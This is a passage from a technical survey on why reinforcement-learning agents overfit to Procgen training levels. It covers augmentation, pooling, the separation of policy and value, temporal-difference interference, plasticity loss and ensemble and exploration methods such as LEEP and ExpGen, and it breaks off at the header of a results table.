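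In BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish, PPO trained on 200 levels scored 4.3 on new levels, and random cropping raised this to 6.7. With cropping, training on 100 levels gave a score of 5.4, still higher than PPO without cropping on 200. In StarPilot, cropping raised the score from 20.3 to 24.3. But in Jumper, where the player navigates varied map layouts, none of the image alterations beat PPO's score of 6.0 with 200 training levels.

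An unsuitable alteration can greatly reduce the score. Random convolution passes the image through a layer of filters with random weights, which changes colours and textures while largely preserving shapes. It comes from a method called network randomisation, which also trains the network to produce similar internal features for the original and altered images. Random convolution lowered the score to 1.2 in BigFish and 11.0 in StarPilot. But in a version of CoinRun where the test levels had unfamiliar backgrounds and characters, it and other colour changes helped more than cropping.

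### Why altered images distort PPO's updates

Some of the damage comes from how PPO uses the altered images. PPO weights each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which should be 1 before the first update on a batch. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the ratio is no longer 1 if the new probability is computed from the altered image and the old one from the original.

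For example, suppose the network gives jumping a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on the altered one. The ratio is then 0.2, although the policy has not changed, and a successful jump counts only a fifth as much as it should. If the probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 5. PPO then ignores a successful jump, because the ratio is above its limit of 1.2, but gives an unsuccessful one five times its proper weight. Using the altered image for both probabilities restores the ratio to 1 but is also incorrect, because the agent chose its actions from the original image.

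Raileanu and colleagues' method, DrAC, keeps altered images out of PPO's objective $J_{\text{PPO}}$ and uses them only in two consistency losses. With $f(s)$ now standing for the altered image, it maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities for the two images differ, and the last term does the same for the value estimates. The weight $\alpha_r$ is 0.1. Training treats the outputs for the original image as fixed targets and adjusts the network to move its outputs for the altered image towards them. With greyscale images and random convolution, RAD did much worse than plain PPO in three games, whereas DrAC did as well or better.

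Both methods assume that the alteration leaves the correct action unchanged. Flipping an image can break this assumption, because left becomes right. Even so, flipping was the best of eight alterations in BossFight, and Raileanu and colleagues found that intuition was a poor way to choose an alteration for each game. They therefore added a version, UCB-DrAC, that chooses the alteration during training. It favours alterations that were followed by high recent returns and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

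### Mixed images and limited information

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that cropping and recolouring produce images too similar to the originals. Their method, mixreg, blends two images from different moments, often from different levels, along with their training signals:

$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

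The signal $y$ can be an advantage or a value target, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 0.7$ and the two advantages are 2 and −1, the blended image gets an advantage of 1.1. Its action is that of the image with the larger share. This trains the network to change its outputs gradually between familiar images, so it is less able to learn a separate response to each level. In some games, blending the images without blending the signals brought no improvement.

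Another approach limits how much information about the image reaches the policy. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, have the network convert each image into a mean and a spread for a list of hidden numbers $z$. The network draws $z$ at random from this distribution and chooses an action based on $z$ alone. The training loss includes the penalty

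$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z \mid s)\,\|\,q(z)\big]$$

where $q(z)$ is the same standard distribution for every image. If the spread is 1, moving the mean of one hidden number by $\mu$ costs $\beta\mu^2/2$. Training therefore preserves a difference between two images only if it improves the objective by more than the cost. Igl and colleagues expect this to help most early in training, when the agent has seen few situations and accidental correlations are common. But recognising a training level can also improve the objective, so the penalty does not single out memorisation.

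The random draws of $z$, like dropout, add noise that can make the agent take a fatal action and miss everything later in the level. The noise also makes PPO's ratios and value estimates less reliable. Igl and colleagues therefore switch it off while the agent acts and when they compute values. They update the policy with a mixture of two gradients, one computed with noise and one without. They call the full method IBAC-SNI.

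Information bottlenecks can also be used with inputs other than images. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gradually increased the penalty during training. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the resulting policy worked with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training.

### Results under one protocol

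The original papers on these methods are hard to compare because they use different games, difficulty settings and numbers of levels. Keshari also found that the published code for RAD, mixreg and IBAC-SNI reports test scores as running averages over several versions of the policy during training, while the code for UCB-DrAC tests a fixed policy.

Raileanu and colleagues ran each of these methods ten times on each of the 16 Procgen games, with 200 easy levels and 25 million training steps. The table shows average scores, scaled so that PPO scores 100 in every game.

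| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Network randomisation | 88 | 78 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103 | 103 |
| mixreg | 104 | 115 |
| RAD, best alteration per game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration per game | 120 | 138 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |

The scores for RAD and DrAC are somewhat inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues chose the best alteration for each game by its score on the test levels. UCB-DrAC did equally well without this advantage. The choice of alteration matters a great deal, since a version of DrAC that picked one at random each time reached only 103 on new levels.

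It may also explain why Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their tests on six games with 500 training levels, mixreg beat cropping, coloured patches and random convolution, some of which did worse than plain PPO. Wang and colleagues did not choose a different alteration for each game, and Raileanu and colleagues also used a version of cropping that works better on Procgen.

The result for IBAC-SNI is doubtful because some of its scores are much higher on new levels than on training levels, including 10.0 versus 8.2 in Maze and 9.8 versus 4.8 in Heist. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the new ones should not be so much easier.

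Averages relative to PPO also exaggerate gains in games where PPO scores poorly. DrAC more than doubled PPO's test score in BigFish, from 4.0 to 8.7, but the maximum is 40. On the scale from blind play (0) to roughly the best achievable score (1), the individual scores give these averages. (The calculation reads PPO's test score in Dodgeball, printed as 11.7, as 1.7, which is the value that fits the published averages.)

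| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| RAD | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DrAC | 0.61 | 0.43 |

About three quarters of RAD's improvement on new levels comes from a smaller gap between training and test scores. For DrAC, the share is about a third, and the rest comes from better play on the training levels. Better training play is still useful, but it can raise a method's test score without reducing overfitting much.

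The source of the gain also depends on the game:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new | DrAC, training | DrAC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| Plunder | 6.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

In BigFish and Plunder, DrAC scored about four points more on both training and new levels, so the gap between them changed little. In Maze and Heist, it scored slightly less on training levels, and the gap was 40 to 50% smaller. But its scores on new levels in these two games were still not far above a blind agent's, which were 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist.

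### Average pooling

Changing the network can have an effect similar to augmentation. IMPALA, still the standard image network for Procgen in 2026, produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. It then flattens these grids into one long list and connects every number in it to the next layer. Each position has its own weights, so what this layer learns about a fish on the left may not apply to a fish on the right.

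In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) replaced the flattening step with average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. They got the idea when a programming mistake removed nearly all the weights in the layer after flattening and the agent still played well. In the double-width network, flattening 64 maps of 8 by 8 cells gives 4,096 numbers, while pooling gives 64, which cuts the total number of parameters from 1.44 million to 0.41 million.

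On the full Procgen benchmark with 200 easy training levels, the largest network with pooling scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest one without it, and had 35% fewer parameters. At double width, the two networks performed almost equally on the training levels, so the gain came mainly from a smaller gap between training and new levels. In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels, pooling improved scores on both training and new levels. Pooling also outperformed three other recent methods for making better use of large networks, two of which did not improve on the original IMPALA network.

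Trumpp and colleagues tested whether position was the reason by shifting all the fish in BigFish images together by up to eight pixels. The original network's action probabilities changed considerably, while those of the network with pooling stayed fairly stable. Pooling also helped most in games where the player moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the original network did better at the easy setting, especially early in training. At the hard setting, this advantage faded and the network with pooling finished ahead. Another version averaged each map down to 2 by 2 cells instead of one number, which preserved some information about position. This version matched the original network in games where the view follows the player and beat it in the others, though by less than full pooling did.

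Song and colleagues found further evidence that a network's structure affects what it memorises. In a simple control task, they showed agents only the irrelevant part of the image, $g_c(s)$, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each level. The shallow DQN network memorised 30 levels, the IMPALA network memorised only two, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even two. But larger networks memorised more in the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, so how much a network memorises probably depends on the kind of detail as well as the network's size.

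Networks designed for photographs did not generalise well either. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them well-known image classifiers, on 100 CoinRun levels. All of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but none scored above 6.5 on new ones. Versions of one classifier with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored between 5 and 5.5 on the new levels.

### Details that matter for the action

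These methods work best on visual details that the agent can safely ignore. Raileanu and colleagues tested this by changing only the background of training images and measuring how much the policy's action probabilities changed. The average change was 0.25 for PPO, compared with 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, which both use augmentation (zero means no change). Augmentation therefore reduced the influence of the background but did not remove it.

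Memorisation of a level's layout is harder to prevent, because the agent needs the layout to choose its actions. Cropping or recolouring a maze leaves the walls and the route to the cheese unchanged, so the agent gets no practice on new routes and can still recognise a training maze by its walls and repeat a memorised route. Training the agent to ignore the walls would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer solve the maze.

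## Why learning values can encourage memorisation

In most Procgen agents, PPO's policy and value function share one network, with separate outputs only at the last layer. From about 2020, several studies found that training them together this way can cause poor transfer, because predicting returns accurately on the training levels depends on details that the policy doesn't need.

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, a game in which the player gets past bombs to reach a goal on the right, worth 10 points. Both levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, one on a black background and the other on blue, and the player should move right in both. But a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, so with a discount factor of 0.999,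 the opening position is worth $10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76$ points in the black level and 9.51 in the blue one.

The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. A network that treats the two openings alike can do no better than predict about 9.64 for both. To reduce the error further, it has to tell the levels apart, for instance by associating black backgrounds with higher values.

This association is useless in a new level. It would do little direct harm in a separate value network, because a trained PPO agent acts on its policy alone. But if the policy and value function share a network, the layers that detect the background also feed the policy, so the agent's actions can come to depend on the background too.

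Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of Plunder and Maze. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but ended training with larger value errors. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during the episode, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Producing such a rise requires information about how many steps remain. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because a larger training set is harder to fit and also improves transfer for other reasons.

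### Phasic policy gradient, DAAC and IDAAC

Using separate networks for the policy and the value function, the obvious remedy, made PPO learn much worse on Procgen (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020, *Phasic Policy Gradient*). Raileanu and Fergus explain that the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so the policy network relies on the value error to learn useful image features.

Phasic policy gradient, or PPG, keeps this benefit by alternating between two phases. In the policy phase, the agent collects a batch of experience, and PPO updates a policy network and a separate value network on it. After 32 such rounds, the auxiliary phase makes six passes over all the stored data. It trains the policy network to minimise the average of

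$$\tfrac12\big(V_{\text{aux}}(s)-V_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

Here $V_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra output of the policy network, used only to train its features. The KL term keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. The policy network still learns from values, but only at intervals and from 32 batches at once.

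Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster rather than to generalise better. They found that one pass over each batch was about right for the policy, while the value function benefited from several more. Ordinary shared training does not allow the two to have different numbers of passes. Keshari notes that PPG's published code doesn't test on separate levels. But according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the top two teams for generalisation in a 2020 Procgen contest both used versions of PPG.

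Raileanu and Fergus's method, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), keeps value predictions out of the policy network altogether. A separate value network supplies the advantage estimates $\hat A$ that PPO needs, and the policy network learns to predict those advantages as well as to act. Its objective is

$$J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_a\big(A_\theta(s,a)-\hat A\big)^2$$

An advantage compares actions from the same state, so most of the effect of the level's length cancels out. In the Ninja example, wasting the first step loses 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one, while the two levels' values differ by 0.25. A network can predict these advantages well without telling the levels apart.

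IDAAC, the "invariant" version, also trains a discriminator. This small network receives the policy network's features for two observations from one episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first observation came earlier. The discriminator learns to guess correctly, while the policy network learns to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log D - \tfrac12\log(1-D)$$

This loss is lowest at $D = \tfrac12$, where the discriminator does no better than chance. Minimising the loss therefore discourages features that reveal how far the agent is through the level.

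The table shows scores on all 16 Procgen games after training on 200 easy levels, scaled so that PPO scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG did best on the training levels, and DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the table provides little evidence that the discriminator helps. On four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version of DAAC whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and a single network that predicted both. Each did worse than DAAC on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

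### Is sharing the problem?

PPG is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It trains the policy network to predict values, which should encourage memorisation, yet it generalises much better than PPO.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to how the value function is trained. They measured the "stiffness" of PPG's value network, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the value error at two states. When stiffness is high, correcting the estimate at one state tends to correct it at the other. In four Procgen games, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. They take this as a sign of memorisation, because each level then supplies fewer samples. But policies usually transfer better when they train on more levels, so a less stiff value network doesn't necessarily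 mean a worse policy.

Their algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), goes back to a single shared network. While the policy trains, a penalty discourages changes to the value estimates. The value function then trains on a large store of data while another penalty discourages changes to the policy. The value estimates are below the true returns early in training and catch up later. Moon and colleagues report that DCPG has higher stiffness than PPG and better Procgen scores than earlier methods, so a policy can share features with a value function without losing its ability to generalise.

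Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information a PPO agent's features hold about which training level it is in. When the policy and the value function had separate networks, the policy's features held 20% less of this information than shared features did, and the value network's features held 35% more. This supports Raileanu and Fergus's claim that the policy and the value function need different features. But the policy's features still held some information about the level.

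Garcin and colleagues also offer an explanation for PPG's success. Some information about values holds across levels, such as that being close to an enemy is bad, and some applies only to one level. They found that training the policy network on values improved performance only with large, varied batches, which favour information that holds across levels.

Two of their results conflict with earlier ones. Predicting advantages made no noticeable difference to Procgen scores, which suggests that DAAC's gains may come more from separating the networks. PPO with fully separate networks did better than shared PPO on both training and new levels, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite, and it's unclear why the results differ.

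### Why temporal-difference updates may generalise poorly

Value networks may also generalise poorly because of how they learn. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Emmanuel Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup turned image classification into a game. The agent first sees an 8 by 8 pixel window at the centre of a picture. At each step it either moves the window to uncover more or names what the picture shows. An episode ends when the agent answers correctly or after 20 steps.

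Researchers trained Q-learning agents and classifiers on the same pictures, tested both on new ones, and measured interference, which is the inner product of the gradients for a pair of inputs. Among Q-learning networks trained on the same number of pictures, those with less interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps, provided there were enough pictures, whereas classifiers with less interference tended to have smaller gaps. Weak interference therefore seems to be a sign of memorisation in Q-learning but not in classification.

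An experiment on three Atari games helps to isolate the effect of bootstrapping. When a network learned to match the fixed value estimates of an already trained agent, an update at one time step also reduced the error at steps up to about ten before and after it. When the network learned from its own bootstrapped targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large. These measurements compare the actual errors before and after an update. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends this method over gradient products, which only approximate the change in error.

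Bengio and colleagues suspect that neighbouring states often receive contradictory corrections. Suppose there are no rewards or discounting, and the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate is 1 below the next, so every correction is upwards and an update at one state helps its neighbours. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, so an update that helps one state harms the next. In their experiments, gradients at neighbouring states became more alike as $\lambda$ approached 1, where learning relies less on bootstrapping.

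*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Clare Lyle and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason why bootstrapping might have this effect. Suppose every estimate is 10 too low and the discount factor is 0.99. The target is then 9.9 too low, so the temporal-difference error is only 0.1. If the estimates alternate between 10 too high and 10 too low from one state to the next, the error is 19.9. Learning from complete returns would give an error of 10 in both cases.

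In a table of values, each pattern of error therefore shrinks at its own rate, in proportion to

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\kappa)t}$$

where $\kappa$ is close to 1 for patterns that barely change from one state to the next and close to −1 for patterns that alternate. Temporal-difference learning removes the jagged errors first and the smooth ones last. But the smooth patterns are the ones a network could most easily extend to new states. In a small control problem, Lyle and colleagues first trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on the correct value function. These networks gave poor estimates for states in between the ones they had trained on.

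### Early damage and fresh networks

A similar effect occurs in supervised learning when the training data change over time. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They altered the data during the first 1,000 passes and used the full, correct data for the rest.

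| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn each pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small sample, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Training error hardly changed, but test error was still higher after 1,500 passes over correct data. The last row most closely resembles reinforcement learning, where an agent at first sees only states near the start and reaches others as it improves.

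Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to "legacy features", which the network learned from early data and kept using because they were good enough. In a further experiment, early features that were almost useless for the final task did little harm, while moderately useful ones did the most. If the damage came mainly from units that had stopped responding, the almost useless features should have done at least as much harm as the moderately useful ones.

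The network's outputs on its training data remain good, so a fresh network can learn from them. Igl and colleagues' iterated relearning (ITER) first trains an agent with PPO. It then trains a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce the old network's action probabilities and value estimates, a process called distillation. The new network also trains on the ordinary reinforcement-learning losses, and the weight on imitation falls gradually to zero. The new network then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Both networks can learn from the same batches, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment.

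On six Procgen games with 500 training levels, ITER improved the average score on new levels for both PPO and the information-bottleneck method IBAC-SNI. In Climber, it raised the test score without raising the training score, which suggests that the agent learned features that generalise better, not just that it played better overall. All the agents already used an L2-type penalty on the weights, so ordinary regularisation had not removed the problem.

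Lyle and colleagues tried a simpler version, distilling the policy once after training. They trained PPO agents on only 10 levels of each Procgen game, then trained fresh networks to copy the agents' action probabilities. The copies scored clearly higher than the originals on new levels in five games, including BigFish and BossFight. Distillation removes both the temporal-difference updates and most of the changes in the data, so this result doesn't show which of them caused the originals' lower scores.

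### Loss of plasticity

More recent work studies a related problem called loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training is less effective than it would be for a freshly initialised network. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes between the ability to keep learning from current data and the ability to transfer what was learned to unseen variations, so a remedy for one may not help the other.

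Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both with PPO. They trained agents over ten rounds in randomly laid-out gridworld mazes, where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. In one condition, each round replaced the previous 100 mazes with new ones from the same distribution. An agent that kept its weights did worse, relative to its first round, than one that restarted from random weights each round. In another condition, each round added 100 mazes to the existing ones. Keeping the weights then helped somewhat on the training mazes, but restarting gave better results on unseen ones.

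Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, prevented the loss on training mazes but had inconsistent effects on new ones. Combining it with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values prevented the loss on both. Across the methods Juliani and Ash compared, the number of "dead" units, which no longer respond to any input, was the best predictor of the change in test performance. This is a correlation, but Igl and colleagues found evidence that dead units are not the main cause, although the two studies used different tasks and kinds of change.

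The timing of the loss agrees better with Igl and colleagues. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that value networks for simulated walking and running robots lost plasticity mostly at the very start of training, and more so when their observations were noisy. When the networks were reset periodically, the drop in plasticity after each reset became smaller.

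### Do policy-gradient methods escape?

Policy-gradient methods avoid only part of the problem. Lyle and colleagues measured "update rank", which is higher when each update affects fewer other states, as in a lookup table. On Procgen, DAAC's separate value network had the highest rank early in training and the policy networks had the lowest. In some games, including BigFish and Heist, keeping value gradients out of the policy network lowered its rank further. Later in training, the policy networks sometimes had a higher rank than the value network.

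Bengio and colleagues also trained agents with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, without a value function. For a fixed number of training pictures, these agents mostly showed no strong link between weak interference and a large generalisation gap.

However, most practical policy-gradient methods use a value function, which can influence the policy even when the two have separate networks. Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's networks increased the information about values in the policy's features by 37%, even though those features were not trained on value error. They attribute this to the advantages, which are computed using the value network and steer the agent towards experience that is informative about values.

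Learning from values does not always give worse results on new levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trained a modified form of Q-learning on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. The method averaged 0.40 on the normalised scale on new levels, compared with 0.33 for published PPO results.

A policy gradient can also encourage memorisation without a value function. It increases the return, and recognising a training level can raise the return, as it did for Bertran and colleagues' speed-running agents.

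## Acting well on an instance the agent is unsure about

The remedies so far try to make a network's choices on new levels more accurate. From 2021, several groups asked instead how an agent should act when its choices may well be wrong. An episode usually lasts many steps, so an agent can often notice a mistake and try something else. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because a well-trained agent rarely makes mistakes on its training levels.

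### A guessing game

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and has to guess again for the same picture.

A DQN agent trained on this game chooses its guess from the picture alone. The picture never changes during an episode, so if the first guess is wrong, the agent repeats it at every later step. A second agent guesses at random after a first mistake, and a third works down its list of labels from the most to the least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones.

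Suppose the evidence from training supports three labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that always repeats its top guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, in which case it stays wrong. If each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an endless series of wrong guesses has a total penalty of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so this agent's average penalty is 4.0. An agent that eliminates each label that proves wrong makes a first mistake with probability 0.4 and a second with probability 0.1, so its average penalty is $0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.49$.

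Elimination requires a memory of earlier guesses. An agent without memory can avoid getting stuck only by guessing at random. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $q_y$ each time, and $y$ is correct with probability $p_y$, the average number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right)$$

This is the average cost at a discount factor of 1. Ghosh and colleagues show that it is lowest when each $q_y$ is proportional to the square root of $p_y$. In the example, the agent should guess the three labels with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives 1.68 wrong guesses on average. Elimination gives 0.5. Guessing each label with its probability of being correct gives 2, the same as ignoring the picture and guessing all three equally often.

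If the agent had only one guess, it should choose the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. It needs memory or randomness because the episode continues after a mistake. This may partly explain why sampling actions helped Keshari's agents in some games.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn this observation into a general model. They start with a prior distribution over decision processes and update it with the evidence $D$ from the training instances, which gives a posterior distribution $P(M \mid D)$. Each candidate process $M$ is an entire family of levels. The candidates all fit what the agent saw in training, but they differ on levels it has not seen.

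The epistemic POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process built from these candidates. Each episode begins with a random draw of one candidate $M$ from the posterior, and the agent acts in that candidate until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. So even if the screen shows everything in the game, the agent doesn't know which candidate is the real one. This uncertainty is epistemic, so more training levels would reduce it.

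Write $R_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in candidate $M$, and $R_{\text{po}}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The central proposition is that if nature draws the true process from the same prior, then

$$R_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[R_M(\pi)\big] = \text{expected test return of } \pi$$

This follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful because it turns generalisation into a kind of problem about which much is already proved. The best policy for a partially observable process generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act at random. The same is therefore true on new levels, even when the agent can observe the full state of the game.

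In the two-door game, the candidates disagree about where the prize is on level 201, so the agent's first choice is no better than chance. If the rules let the agent walk back, a policy that tries the other door after finding an empty room gets every prize on new levels. It earns nothing extra on the 200 training levels, where the agent already knows the right door.

### Why the best policy in training can be a poor one

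In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in a fixed set of zoos, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo, the map is better only if the robot can read an unfamiliar drawing correctly more than 95% of the time. Training on a few zoos rewards map-reading whether or not the robot can do this, much as training on a few levels rewards speed-running.

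A policy can even be optimal in almost every candidate and still do worse on average than random actions. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point per step in 99% of the candidates and loses 200 in the other 1%, while waiting earns nothing. Always pressing is optimal with probability 0.99, but it averages $0.99 - 2 = -1.01$ points per step. An agent that presses at random half of the time loses half as much.

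The best choice may also be suboptimal in every candidate. Suppose one button earns 1 point, another loses 2, and the agent does not know which is which. For an agent without memory, each button is worth −0.5 on average, so it should wait, even though waiting is a mistake in both candidates. No method that combines the two candidates' optimal policies would lead the agent to wait, because neither policy ever does.

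An agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, so an entropy bonus, which makes a policy more random everywhere, is not a reliable remedy. Suppose an agent without memory makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal lies at the end of either the all-left path or the all-right path. The agent should choose the first turn at random and then keep turning the same way, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also takes the wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other 19 junctions, it succeeds on only about 7%.

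All of these results depend on the posterior, and nobody knows how to compute one for a game played from pixels, so the theory describes a good policy without providing a way to train it.

### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues approximate the posterior with LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), an algorithm that trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. A sample of 200 drawn this way from 200 levels contains about 127 different ones, so each policy misses some levels that others train on. Where the policies disagree, the training levels probably don't determine the right action.

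The agent acts on a combined policy that gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{comb}}(a \mid s) \propto \max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)$$

Suppose three members go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The maximum across members is 0.9 for both actions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 70% of the time. Each member trains with PPO plus a penalty, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{comb}}]$, for differing from the combined policy, so the members learn behaviour that a single policy can reproduce.

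After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, whereas LEEP's did not. Removing the penalty or replacing the maximum with an average made LEEP worse in Maze. Distral, an older method that also links several policies but aims to speed up training, did not improve scores on new levels.

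*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later tested LEEP on all 16 games, and it did less well. After 25 million steps, it beat PPO on new levels only in Maze, Heist and BigFish. In the other 13 games, it scored lower than PPO on training levels too, often by a wide margin (5.3 against 29.0 in StarPilot), so LEEP had trouble even learning to play them.

### Exploring a new level

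When the members of LEEP's ensemble disagree, the agent acts more randomly, which is a slow way to search a maze. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random steps with the actions of a policy trained to explore.

They first argue that ignoring irrelevant details, the aim of image augmentation, cannot solve Maze. If the walls and the cheese are made invisible, the agent has hardly any detail to overfit to. But an agent with memory can still work out which training maze it is in by bumping into walls, and then follow a memorised route. They trained such an agent on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them but did only about as well as random play on new ones.

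Their exploration policy earns no points from the game. Instead, its reward at each step is

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar images from earlier in the same episode, and both images are averaged down to 21 by 21 pixels. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has seen since the level began. In Maze, the trained agent visits every cell it can reach and avoids the cheese, because reaching it would end the episode.

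This behaviour carried over to new levels much better than the pursuit of points did. After training on 200 levels, these were the gaps between training and new levels, in per cent:

| Game | Exploring | Seeking points |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an exploration policy has less to memorise because it contains no information about where the rewards are in the training levels. This fits the bound of Bertran and colleagues, which implies a small generalisation gap when the policy contains little information about its training levels. The suggestion doesn't explain why the policy still works when the walls are new, since walls affect exploration as much as they affect the search for cheese. Zisselman and colleagues leave this question open.

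The full method, ExpGen, combines the exploration policy with ten ordinary policies. At each step, each of the ten selects an action. If enough of them select the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent follows the exploration policy for a small, random number of steps, which may bring it to a place where enough of the ten select the same action again. Randomising the number of steps prevents a loop in which the exploration policy moves the agent forward and the ten policies move it straight back.

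The table shows scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, from the previous section, keeps value predictions out of the policy network. ExpGen can use either PPO or IDAAC to train its ten policies.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
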